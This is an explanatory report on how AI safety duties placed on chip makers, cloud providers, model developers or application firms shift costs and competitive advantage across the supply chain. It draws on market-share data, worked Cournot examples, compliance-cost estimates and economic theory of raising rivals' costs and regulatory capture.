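# Who Gains When AI Safety Rules Fall on Chips, Clouds, Models or Applications

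## The AI supply chain and the safety duties placed on it

An AI product reaches its user through a chain of firms. Some design chips, some fill data centres with those chips and rent out the computing power, some train models on the rented machines, and some turn the models into products. Governments have begun to write safety rules for this chain, and each rule falls on particular firms. In November 2025, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports*, Microsoft, Amazon and the model developer Anthropic were backing a bill to limit chip exports by Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, and Nvidia objected. The bill's backers were Nvidia's customers, which raises the question of whether a firm's place in the chain predicts the safety rules it will favour, and what that should mean for someone judging such a rule.

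### Four layers

The AI supply chain has roughly four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Chips are furthest upstream, nearest the raw inputs, and applications are furthest downstream, nearest the user.

Chip firms sell AI accelerators, processors that run a great many calculations at once. Nvidia and AMD design accelerators but pay other companies to make them, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. The OECD study *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* reports that TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. Chip designers control who gets the newest chips, how many and how soon. Nvidia also controls CUDA, the software most developers use to run AI programs on its chips, which makes it expensive for them to switch away from Nvidia.

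Estimates of Nvidia's market share depend on which chips are counted. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives it about 90% of the accelerator market. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, put Nvidia's chips at just over 60% of all AI computing power in January 2026. Epoch AI's figure is lower, probably because it includes the chips that Google and Amazon design and install in their own data centres. The higher figure describes Nvidia's hold over buyers who must shop on the open market. If the lower figure is right, a chip rule covering only Nvidia would miss more than a third of the world's AI computing power.

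Cloud providers buy those accelerators, along with buildings, cooling and electricity, and rent out the computing power. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates that the three largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, received 26%, 19% and 16% of worldwide cloud spending in the third quarter of 2026. Customers spent $168 billion that quarter, though the total includes ordinary hosting and storage as well as AI. Chip ownership is a better guide to AI in particular. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

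A cloud provider can identify its customers and cut them off. It often sells AI models as well as renting out computing power. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the think tank CERRE, describes the largest clouds as an important channel through which developers sell their models.

Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind buy computing power, data and scarce expertise, and sell access to the finished model by subscription or by the amount of text it processes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their machines from the big clouds, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. A developer controls what goes into training, what the model will refuse to do and who may use it. It gives up most of that control when it publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone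 can download and run.

Market shares for models are hard to find. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts firms and models instead. Nine developers offered language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024, and 47 did by April 2026. The leader on quality and price changes every few months. The OECD's economists still call the market highly oligopolistic, because entry costs so much.

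Application firms buy access to a model and sell a finished product built on it. Harvey sells software to law firms, Abridge drafts doctors' notes, and Microsoft builds its Copilot assistant into office programs. These firms control who uses the system, for what, and with how much human checking. A single market share figure for application firms would mean little, because a contract reviewer and a tool for writing up medical appointments don't compete for the same customers.

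### Firms at several layers

Vertical integration means that one firm owns, or holds a large stake in, businesses at more than one layer. A brewery that owns pubs is vertically integrated.

Google is the most complete example of a company that spans the AI supply chain. It designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and Epoch AI estimates that it held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of these chips. It rents some of that power to others, trains the Gemini models, and uses Gemini in its own products. Google is both a supplier and a rival to Anthropic, which rents TPUs and competes with Gemini. Huxiu reports that Google and Amazon now also sell their own chips to other companies, while remaining among Nvidia's main customers.

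Amazon and Microsoft entered the model layer largely by investing in outside laboratories. Amazon put a further $4 billion into Anthropic in November 2024, and Anthropic named Amazon's cloud as its primary training partner. Microsoft has a similar long-standing partnership with OpenAI. In *On Labs and Fabs*, Aguirre (2024) mapped 300 pairwise relationships among 25 leading companies and found that laboratories and clouds were usually linked by partnerships. Aguirre suggests that one likely reason is that laboratories want to secure enough computing power for large training runs. The terms of these partnerships can matter a good deal to rivals, even when no company has been acquired.

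Nvidia has invested downstream in CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI computing, and agreed to buy whatever capacity CoreWeave cannot sell through 2032, according to the OECD. A cloud rule that drove away CoreWeave's customers could therefore leave Nvidia paying for the unsold capacity.

Model developers are also moving into chips and cloud services. OpenAI is developing a chip with Broadcom. Anthropic entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud companies in 2026 with 2% of the market, presumably because Synergy counts sales of model access as a cloud service. Epoch AI records an unusual deal between two competing model developers, in which Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre and part of a second from Elon Musk's xAI for up to $15 billion a year.

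| Firm | Chips | Cloud | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs and sells its own | Yes | Yes, plus a stake in Anthropic | Yes |
| Amazon | Designs and sells its own | Yes | Yes, plus a stake in Anthropic | Yes |
| Microsoft | Designs its own | Yes | Yes, plus a stake in OpenAI | Yes |
| Nvidia | Market leader | Stake in CoreWeave | Some open-weight models | Little |
| OpenAI | Developing one | Mostly rents | Yes | Yes |
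| Anthropic | Mostly rents | Mostly rents | Yes | Yes |
| CoreWeave | Buys | Yes | No | No |
| Harvey | No | Rents | Mostly buys access | Yes |

A safety rule affects a firm in the top rows through more than one of its businesses. Google might pay for a new duty as a model developer and recover some of the money by selling cloud services to other developers, so even an accurate complaint about the cost would cover only part of the rule's effect on Google. Harvey has only one business, so a rule either helps or hurts it.

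### What each layer can be made to do

A safety duty is a legal obligation to prevent, test for, report or pay for harm from AI. Different duties suit different layers of the supply chain because companies at each layer control different things.

- On chips: export licences, which require government permission before a maker ships to certain countries or buyers, and location checks, which show roughly where a chip is after its sale.
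- On clouds: customer checks, which oblige a provider to verify who is renting large amounts of computing power and sometimes to report or refuse them.
- On models: tests for dangerous abilities before release, outside audits, and reports to an authority when something goes wrong.
- On applications: sector rules, such as those for medical devices, lending or driving, which apply to a product with AI inside it as they do to any other.

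Liability, the duty to pay for harm after the event, can attach to any of the four.

Recent American drafts lean towards regulating models. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill of June 2026, would require audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes a proposal that deals mainly with the developers of frontier models, those among the most capable of their time, and leaves most firms that merely deploy AI outside its direct scope. The proposal could still affect those firms indirectly, since a developer that pays for audits may pass the cost on to the firms that buy its model.

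Several of these duties can target the same harm. Suppose a government wants to stop a criminal gang from using AI to break into hospital computers. It could try to keep advanced chips out of the gang's hands, require cloud providers to check who is renting from them, require developers to test whether their models help with such attacks and block that help, or require firms that sell security tools to vet their buyers. Each approach would fail in some cases, and each would impose the initial cost on a different set of companies. When several approaches would work tolerably well, firms have reason to argue hard over which one the law adopts.

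### Complements, derived demand and margins

Three ideas from economics explain why a rule on one layer moves money at the others.

Two goods are complements when a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. Models and chips are complements because people use models more when they are cheaper, and running them then takes more chips. Recent prices are consistent with this. The OECD's quality-adjusted index of language-model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Over the first months of 2026, the hourly price of renting an accelerator rose by about 30%, which Epoch AI attributed mainly to how fast OpenAI and Anthropic were buying computing power. Demand for chips also rises because better models attract customers and because AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, process far more text per task than chatbots do.

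Derived demand is demand for an input that exists only because people buy the final product. A miller sells flour because people eat bread, so a tax that raises the price of bread hurts the miller even if flour itself is untaxed. Demand for chips and rented computing power is derived in the same way. A rule that slowed the sale of AI to hospitals would reduce orders at cloud providers and eventually at Nvidia, even if it never mentioned chips. The effect might be small, since hospitals are one group of buyers among many.

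Gross margin, the profit margin most often quoted for chips, is the share of the price left after subtracting the cost of making the product, but not expenses such as advertising and head office. Huxiu puts Nvidia's gross margin at 75%, about 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's, on high-end accelerators that sell for around $30,000 each. At that margin, each chip costs about $7,500 to make, and each lost sale costs Nvidia about $22,500 in gross profit.

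A firm with wide margins can therefore absorb the cost of complying with a rule, but it also has a great deal to lose from any rule that reduces sales. A firm with thin margins can absorb less and has less to lose. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many of the newer cloud companies will find profitability "a huge challenge" over the coming years. Customer checks that Amazon would hardly notice could be a serious expense for one of them.

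### Interest, motive and merit

It is often easy to guess from a firm's layer and margins which side of a rule it will take, but it is also easy to read too much into the guess. A firm may profit from a safety rule without supporting it for the money, and its profit certainly does not mean that the rule is unnecessary.

The positions Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia took on the export bill also match their commercial interests, though each may be sincere. Microsoft and Amazon buy accelerators in enormous numbers, and they supported the bill, which would have put American orders ahead of foreign ones. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* reports that Nvidia, which wanted to go on selling abroad, called the plan unnecessary interference in the market. Whether fewer advanced chips in China would make anyone safer depends on what China would do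 with them and what it could build without them, not on which companies profit. Commercial interest also doesn't reliably predict a company's position. Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and by Reuters' account it had taken no position on the bill.

A backer's interest in a bill justifies suspicion of its details. The OECD warns that dominant, vertically integrated firms could shape regulation through undue influence. Such influence would be easiest to hide in the parts of a bill that few people read, such as the size threshold, the list of exemptions or the date a duty begins. A reader who knows that a bill's backers buy chips can check the clause on who gets chips first, and may still decide it is a good one.

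## Tracing what a safety rule costs each layer

Before asking who gains from a safety rule, it helps to work out who pays for it. The firm that the law names pays first. It then tries to recover the money from its customers or suppliers, and some of the cost usually ends up with firms that the rule never mentions. Anyone can trace it in five steps:

1. Find the firm that must do the work and estimate what the work costs.
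2. Separate the cost that grows with every unit sold from the cost that the firm pays once, however much it sells.
3. Work out how much of the per-unit cost the firm can add to its price.
4. Work out how many fewer units customers buy at the new price.
5. Multiply each layer's margin by its new sales, take off any one-off cost, and compare the result with what the layer earned before.

The starting prediction is that a firm loses when a rule raises costs at another layer. The layers are complements, so when one becomes more expensive, customers buy less of all of them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, made this point about rules on applications, which can reduce model developers' sales by discouraging customers from adopting AI. The prediction can fail, most obviously when a rule raises the costs of a firm's rivals more than its own.

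### Two labs and a cloud

An example with made-up numbers shows how the loss spreads. Two labs rent computing power from a cloud and sell the same kind of model access. The price of a unit is 100 minus the total number of units the two labs sell, so a lab that sells more pushes the price down for both. Each lab pays 40 to supply a unit, of which 10 is the cloud's margin and 30 covers electricity, machines and staff. The cloud keeps its margin at 10 because competing clouds would undercut a higher one.

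Each lab chooses how much to sell, taking the other's amount as given. Economists call this Cournot competition. If the labs sell q₁ and q₂ units, the first lab's profit is

(100 − q₁ − q₂ − 40) × q₁

which is largest when q₁ = (60 − q₂) / 2. The labs are identical, so q₁ = q₂ = 20. Together they sell 40 units at a price of 60. Each lab makes 20 on each of its 20 units and earns 400, and the cloud earns 10 × 40 = 400. For any unit cost c, the same algebra gives each lab sales of (100 − c) / 3 and a profit equal to the square of that number.

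Now suppose a rule requires both labs to run a safety check that costs 6 per unit. Their unit cost rises to 46, each sells 54 / 3 = 18 units, and each earns 18² = 324. Total sales fall to 36 and the price rises to 64. The cloud's income falls by a tenth to 360, even though the rule places no requirements on it.

The labs spend 216 on checks but lose only 152 between them, because the higher price recovers 4 of every 6 they spend. Customers also lose 152, because the gap between the most they would have paid and what they did pay shrinks from 800 to 648. The cloud loses 40, which brings the total to 344. The total is more than the checks cost because the labs no longer sell four units that were worth more to customers than they cost to supply. The example leaves out the harm that the checks prevent. If preventing that harm is worth more than 344, the rule is worth having even though it leaves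 every firm in the example worse off.

### The same duty on the cloud

Suppose the law instead obliges clouds to run the checks, still at 6 per unit. Every cloud has the same duty, so none can undercut the others by skipping it, and all raise their prices by 6. The labs again pay 46 per unit, sell 36 units and earn 324 each. The cloud collects 16 per unit above its other costs, spends 6 on the check, keeps 10 and earns 360. Every number is the same as before. Petrol taxes work the same way. If the pump price can adjust, the filling station and the driver each end up paying the same amount whichever of them the law collects the tax from.

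Firms argue about which layer should carry a duty because real markets often lack the conditions that make the two cases equal. The table changes one condition at a time.

| Case | Each lab earns | Units sold | The cloud earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 400 | 40 | 400 |
| 6 per unit on the labs | 324 | 36 | 360 |
| 6 per unit on the cloud, which passes on all of it | 324 | 36 | 360 |
| 6 per unit on the cloud, which passes on half | 361 | 38 | 266 |
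| 6 per unit on the cloud, whose contracts fix its price | 400 | 40 | 160 |
| 6 per unit on this cloud, while an exempt cloud takes its customers | 400 | 40 | 0 |
| A single payment of 100 by each lab | 300 | 40 | 400 |
| A single payment of 200 by the cloud | 400 | 40 | 200 |

Existing contracts make the largest difference that firms can foresee. A cloud provider that has fixed its price for three years must pay for the checks out of its margin, which falls from 10 to 4. Each lab is then 76 better off than if it carried the duty itself, and the cloud provider is 200 worse off. The difference disappears when the contracts expire and the provider can raise its price, so a fight over which layer carries the duty may be about who pays for the first few years. Contracts can also move a loss from one layer to another, as Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave would.

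Bargaining power matters because the firm that carries the duty has to ask the other for a better price. A large lab might refuse half of the cloud's price increase, as in the fourth row. If the law put the duty on the lab instead, the lab would have to win the same amount as a discount, and refusing a price rise is usually easier than getting a price cut. If the two sides renegotiated freely every month, it would again make no difference which firm carried the duty.

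Foreign or exempt rivals can leave a regulated company unable to pass on any of its costs. Labs that can rent from a cloud outside the law's reach can avoid the regulated cloud's extra 6, though some would stay because moving is expensive and some customers care where their data is stored. A duty on the labs themselves would apply whichever cloud they used.

Fixed costs, which a firm pays once however much it sells, also stay with the firm the law imposes them on, at least for a while. Paying 100 for an audit doesn't change what it costs a lab to supply one more unit, so the lab sells as much as before at the same price, and the cloud loses nothing. The result changes if the payment is large enough to drive a lab out. If each lab had to pay 450, neither could cover it from its profit of 400. If one left, the other would sell 30 units at a price of 70, earn 900 and keep 450 after paying. That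 is 50 more than it would earn with no rule, even though the rule applies equally to both labs. The cloud's income would fall to 300.

### Liability and burden shifting

Liability sometimes behaves like a per-unit cost and sometimes like a fixed one. A cloud provider that expects regular claims can insure against them and add the premium to its price. It can't charge last year's customers for a court judgment it didn't expect, and if it raises this year's price, it will lose business to competitors. A firm that fears an unexpected judgment therefore has good reason to want someone else to bear the liability.

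Burden shifting means moving a duty or liability from one's own layer to another. Firms can try to do this by lobbying over a law's text or by writing terms for their customers. The second method has limits. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that a firm building on someone else's model must meet the EU AI Act's requirements for its own system, whether or not the model's developer has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Presumably the developer also can't meet its own duties just by telling customers to comply.

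Some developers write such sentences anyway. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined references to the Act on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. References were rare. Those in model descriptions mostly claimed compliance or assigned responsibility to downstream users, and few explained how anyone would comply. A line in a model description takes little effort to write, so this is weak evidence about what large firms negotiate in private contracts, but it suggests that people who publish models readily pass responsibility downstream.

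### Published estimates of compliance costs

Most published estimates of compliance costs count staff hours, outside evaluators and documents, which are largely fixed costs. They mostly leave out per-unit costs, such as running a safety filter on every query. They also leave out sales lost while a firm finishes its tests.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how firms might sidestep the EU Act, collects earlier estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing an AI system into compliance and up to 17% on top of development costs. The European Commission's 2021 assessment put a quality management system at about €330,000 and technical documentation at €20,000 to €30,000. A firm sets up its quality system once, so a firm with fifty products can spread the cost across them, while a firm with one product can't. A single percentage for all firms misses this difference. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory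 patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), a commentary hostile to state-by-state rules, objects to a 17% estimate for treating compliance as a cost that varies with a firm's size.

Slides from the Council of the EU on simplifying the AI Act describe compliance costs as very high for small businesses with limited legal resources. When the Commission proposed simpler duties for smaller firms in November 2025, Eunews (2025) reported an expected saving of at least €225 million a year. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a larger figure, up to €5 billion by 2029, but it covers a whole package of digital laws.

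General-purpose models, which can serve many uses, have separate duties under the Act. Signing the code of practice is a way to show compliance with these duties and adds no legal duties of its own. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of what compliance costs for these models. It was published by The Future Society, a non-profit that was arguing for stricter rules, and it is based on a demanding European Parliament draft that predates the final Act. For a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations, it estimated €362,500 for internal tests (five extra staff for three months on San Francisco salaries), about €101,000 for outside evaluators and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total was roughly €824,000, or 1.34% of the investment in the model. For a model trained with a hundred times as much computing, the investment was 33 times larger, but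 the compliance cost rose only to about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the investment.

Those percentages are low partly because The Future Society counted the full price of the chips as investment in a single model, although a developer can reuse them. But if one counts only staff and electricity, compliance still comes to less than 3% at every size the organization considered.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes New York's RAISE Act, which covers developers of frontier models. Rinehart asked several language models to read the bill and estimate the hours a developer would need to comply. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $395 an hour, a contract rate for software engineers that Rinehart quotes elsewhere, the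 highest first-year estimate comes to about $1.1 million. The bill applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train. Rinehart's figures lead to a sum about the same size as the one a supporter of another law reached by a quite different method.

Rinehart's figures are now probably too high for New York, because the legislature rewrote the Act. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It replaces the original safety protocol with a published "frontier AI framework" (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The bill that Rinehart priced required regular outside audits, but the final Act doesn't, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That article calls Illinois's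 annual audits, due from 2028, the first of their kind. New York's final Act also makes large developers pay a share of the regulator's expenses (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*), a cost that Rinehart's estimate doesn't include.

Cost estimates for California's frontier AI law, SB 53, are hard to find. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists provisions of an earlier bill that legislators left out, including yearly outside audits and fines of up to 30% of computing costs. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. California does have official estimates for its privacy rules, which affect firms that use AI to make decisions about people. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, reports the state's estimate of 120 hours, or about $6,800, for a first risk assessment. Two of the language models he used,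 Claude and Grok, gave estimates of 400 to 580 hours for the same task. Neither the state's estimate nor the models' estimates deserve much trust. Rinehart cites a federal audit of 200 official paperwork estimates that found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

Compliance costs may also fall. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own.

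For a frontier developer, the duties now in law look like a small version of the single payment of 100 in the table, and they should barely affect the clouds and chip makers upstream. If one of those firms fights a documentation rule hard, it is probably worried about something else, such as delayed releases or stricter rules later. The same sum matters far more to an application firm. If it expects to earn €300,000 from a hiring tool and the quality system costs €330,000, it won't build the tool, and the developer and the cloud both lose a customer.

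### When firms compete on quality

The two labs compete only on how much they sell, but application firms also compete on quality, which can reverse the starting prediction. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies a theoretical market with one model provider and two rival application firms. Its real-life example is Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which both sell legal assistants built on OpenAI's models.

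The provider moves first and sets two prices: one for fine-tuning, which is further training on a firm's own data, and one for each use of the finished model. Each firm then decides how much data to clean and send for fine-tuning. More data makes a better product, but the cost of cleaning it and the provider's computing cost both rise with the square of the amount. Finally the firms set their own prices. Demand for each firm's product is

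1 − own price − a × (own price − rival's price) + own quality + b × (own quality − rival's quality)

where a and b measure how readily customers switch over price and over quality.

Qian and colleagues studied competition policy and computing subsidies, and didn't model safety duties. But they did model what happens when computing for fine-tuning gets cheaper. Reversing their result shows the effect of a safety duty that makes it more expensive, which is in the last row below.

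| Change | Provider | Application firms | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiercer price competition between application firms | Loses if quality competition is intense, otherwise gains | Sometimes gain | Gain if computing or data-cleaning costs are high, otherwise lose |
| Fiercer quality competition between them | Gains | Lose | Gain |
| Computing subsidy | Gains | Lose if computing costs are high, otherwise gain | Gain, but by more than the subsidy costs only if computing and data-cleaning costs are low |
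| Dearer computing | Loses | Gain if computing costs are already high, otherwise lose | Lose |

Parts of the paper's policy discussion state the cost conditions backwards, so its numbered propositions are more reliable.

Two competing application firms can gain when computing gets more expensive, because each buys fine-tuning partly to keep up with the other. When the price of fine-tuning rises, both buy less and save on cleaning data, and neither falls behind, but their customers get worse products. The provider may also charge the firms less for each use, since worse products attract fewer users. If fine-tuning was already so expensive that the firms bought little of it, the higher price costs them little, and they save more than that.

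The model has a single provider, so application firms can't switch, as real ones can. It also assumes that running the finished AI model costs the provider nothing, so it can't show the effect of a safety check on every use, like the one that cost 6 per unit in the earlier example. Qian and colleagues give a formula for the point at which application firms start to gain, but no measured value. Either supporting or opposing a rule on computing could therefore fit an application firm's commercial interest.

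## Testing whether a rule costs rivals more

A firm can gain from a rule that costs it money, provided the rule costs its competitors enough more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. To test a proposed safety duty for this effect, an analyst can estimate how much it would add to each firm's costs, then check whether the differences are large enough to leave any firm better off than it would be with no rule.

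*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells below cost to drive competitors out. The predator loses money immediately, usually faster than its smaller victim, and may never recover it. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can gain immediately, even if the rivals survive, because "it is better to compete against high cost firms than low cost ones." A mandatory product standard might shut rivals out at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it.

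*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) gives the example of *Pennington*, an American antitrust case in which a large coal producer allegedly induced the miners' union to drive up wages. An industry-wide contract set the same wage for everyone, but it raised small mines' costs more because they used more labour relative to machinery. A safety duty can work in the same way when every firm has to do the same thing and some firms find it much harder.

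### The two-to-one condition

How much more the rivals must pay depends on the market. Take the two labs from the earlier example, now called Lab A and Lab B. Each pays 40 to supply a unit, and the price is 100 minus their combined sales. Write c for a lab's unit cost and q for its sales. Lab A does best by selling

q(A) = (100 − c(A) − q(B)) / 2

and Lab B's best choice has the same form with the letters swapped. Putting Lab B's choice into Lab A's gives

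q(A) = (100 − 2 × c(A) + c(B)) / 3

Lab A's margin on each unit equals the number of units it sells, so its profit is the square of that expression:

(100 − 2 × own cost + rival's cost)² / 9

A lab's own unit cost affects its profit twice as much as its rival's does, and in the opposite direction. Lab A therefore gains from a rule only if the rule raises Lab B's unit cost by more than twice as much as Lab A's.

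Suppose a safety check adds 2 to Lab A's unit cost and 10 to Lab B's, perhaps because Lab A has already written software that automates most of the check. Lab A's profit rises from 400 to 484 and Lab B's falls from 400 to 196. The table compares this with other ways the cost might be divided between the labs.

| Added cost per unit | Lab A earns | Lab B earns | Price | The cloud earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
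| None | 400 | 400 | 60 | 400 |
| 6 for both | 324 | 324 | 64 | 360 |
| 4 for A, 6 for B | 374 | 300 | 63.3 | 367 |
| 2 for A, 10 for B | 484 | 196 | 64 | 360 |
| 6 for A, none for B | 256 | 484 | 62 | 380 |

Total sales depend only on the sum of the two labs' costs, and 2 plus 10 is the same as 6 plus 6. Customers and the cloud are therefore exactly as badly off as they were when both labs paid 6. An independent cloud has the same reason to oppose the rule as before, while Lab A now has a reason to support it. (A cloud that owns part of Lab A is in a different position, which depends on the size of its stake.)

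When the rule's costs are 4 for Lab A and 6 for Lab B, Lab A's share of sales rises from 50% to about 53%, but it earns 26 less than it would with no rule. People can easily see a rising market share and mistake it for a gain. Lab A would oppose this rule, though it might ask for a version that raised Lab B's costs more.

The two-to-one ratio applies to a market with two labs and this demand curve. With n labs of the same kind, a lab gains only if its rivals' cost increases add up to more than n times its own. For example, if there are four labs and one lab's cost rises by 3, that lab gains if the other three each face an increase of more than 4. If the rule affects only one of its rivals, that rival's cost must rise by more than 12 for the lab to gain.

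Salop and Scheffman's own model has one large firm that sets the price and a fringe of small firms that follow it. The large firm gains if the rule pushes up the price it can charge, at its existing level of sales, by more than it pushes up its average cost. In that set-up the small firms' cost of supplying one more unit must rise by more than the large firm's average cost multiplied by

1 + (elasticity of demand) / (small firms' market share × elasticity of their supply)

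An elasticity is the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1% change in price. If the small firms hold half the market, their supply elasticity is 2 and the demand elasticity is 1, the multiple is again 2. If customers are much less sensitive to price and the demand elasticity is 0.25, the multiple falls to 1.25. If the demand elasticity is 1 but the small firms hold only a fifth of the market, the multiple rises to 3.5, because raising costs for a few small competitors does little to the price. So a firm that already dominates its market may have less to gain from this kind of rule than its critics suppose.

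Antitrust lawyers use a related test. Krattenmaker and Salop's *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (1986) is about contracts that tie up suppliers, but its two questions also suit a safety rule. The first is whether the conduct unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs, and the second is whether that lets the firm raise its price above the competitive level. If a small lab can buy compliance cheaply from a specialist, the rule does not significantly raise its costs. If the rule badly hurts one lab while ten others carry on as before, the price barely moves and no firm gains power over customers.

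### Duties that drive a rival out

Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory focused on variable (per-unit) costs. Fixed costs, which make up most of the estimated cost of AI duties, don't change prices or sales while both labs stay in business, so they can help a lab only by driving out a competitor or keeping a new one from starting.

Suppose Lab A still spends 40 to supply each unit, but Lab B is less efficient and spends 55. They sell 25 and 10 units at a price of 65, and earn 625 and 100. A law now requires a safety audit that costs each lab 150. Lab B can't cover it and closes. Lab A then sells 30 units at a price of 70 and earns 900, or 750 after paying for the audit, which is 125 more than it earned without the law. The cloud makes 10 a unit from either lab, so its earnings fall from 350 to 300.

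An audit costing 50 would leave both labs in business and Lab A 50 worse off. Lab A gains only if the audit costs more than 100, which makes Lab B leave, and less than 275, the cost that would cancel Lab A's gain from being alone. The labs' starting gap in efficiency also determines which one closes, whereas the earlier example with two identical labs left that open.

A common mistake is to apply the two-to-one test to a fixed cost divided by sales. An audit costing 50 comes to 2 a unit for Lab A and 5 a unit for Lab B, a ratio of 2.5, yet Lab A still loses. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) explains that this happens because the price depends on the cost of supplying the last unit, while the burden on a firm depends on its average cost. The paper makes an exception for firms deciding whether to enter a market, because their average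 cost determines whether they supply any units at all.

The argument also implies that, in a market with many competing firms, the firms as a group can gain from a rule that raises only their own costs. This can happen if the rule raises the cost of supplying only the most expensive units, such as those from the oldest machines, because that raises the price of every unit. Like a cartel, the rule makes every firm sell a little less. A single dominant firm can't gain this way because it could already have cut its own output.

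Drug approval and banking rules can impose heavy fixed duties. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a blog post, describes the economist Sam Peltzman's view that large drug companies handle the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective far better than small innovators do. It also reports that the administrative costs of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, led many smaller banks to leave the market. Peltzman accepts that both sets of rules might still be worth having.

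### Whether the firm can get the rule

Profiting from a rule is easier than obtaining one, because the firms that would lose have reason to resist. The Chicago economist George Stigler nevertheless argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He thought industries would usually prefer limits on new competitors to cash from the state, since newcomers would take a share of the cash. Economists now associate the article with the phrase "regulatory capture", but Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used it there.

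Stigler's evidence included weight limits on lorries in the early 1930s, when American railways were losing short-distance freight to road haulage. Texas and Louisiana limited a lorry to a 7,000-pound load if it served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. The damage a heavy lorry does to roads doesn't depend on how many stations it serves, so the difference in limits is strong evidence that the railways wanted the rule. Across 48 states, Stigler also found tighter limits on four-wheeled lorries where railway hauls were shorter, which is where lorries competed hardest with trains.

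Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz treat a fight over a rule as an auction. Firms bid through lobbying, litigation and research, and the side with more at stake can credibly threaten to spend more. In the two-to-one example, Lab A gains 84 and Lab B loses 204, so Lab B should be willing to outspend Lab A and block the rule. In the audit example, Lab A gains 125 and Lab B loses only 100, so Lab A should win. By this reasoning, a rule is more dangerous when it drives a weak competitor out of the market.

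Firms that haven't entered the market yet are even weaker opponents. They have no revenue or investment there to protect, so they will spend little on fighting a rule that keeps them out. But a newcomer's extra supply would lower the price as much as an existing rival's, so an established firm gets the same protection by blocking newcomers and faces less opposition. The model assumes that customers don't organise at all and that producers organise perfectly, and neither is exactly true. It is more useful for finding where problems might arise than for predicting which bills will pass.

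### What happened under earlier rules

Researchers rarely see what a rule adds to each firm's unit costs, so they look for its effects in share prices, profits, wages and market shares. The results are mixed, even for a single rule.

The most contested case is the American limit on cotton dust, which causes lung disease in textile workers. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set the standard, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1981. *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* (Feroz, Haag and Raab, 1995) summarises a 1982 study of fourteen textile firms by Maloney and McCormick. They compared the firms' monthly share returns in 1980, the year the standard took effect, with the returns that movements in the wider market would predict. The firms did better than predicted, which suggests that investors expected the standard to help them.

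Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*. They used daily returns around seventeen events in the standard's history, which leaves less room for unrelated news to affect the result. No single event moved share prices by a statistically significant amount. Taken together, the events suggested that investors expected the industry to lose or to be unaffected, with a best estimate that cotton firms lost about 23% of their market value. Larger cotton firms had no advantage. The later study deserves more weight because the earlier evidence for a gain came from only fourteen firms over one year.

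Feroz and colleagues used a third method, comparing how efficiently textile and clothing firms turned assets, equity and spending into revenue between 1974 and 1991. Firms were more efficient after 1980, and large firms more so than small ones. They think the standard pushed mills into buying modern machinery that also cut their costs. But the number of firms was falling throughout the period and imports were rising, so weak mills may have closed for other reasons, leaving the efficient ones.

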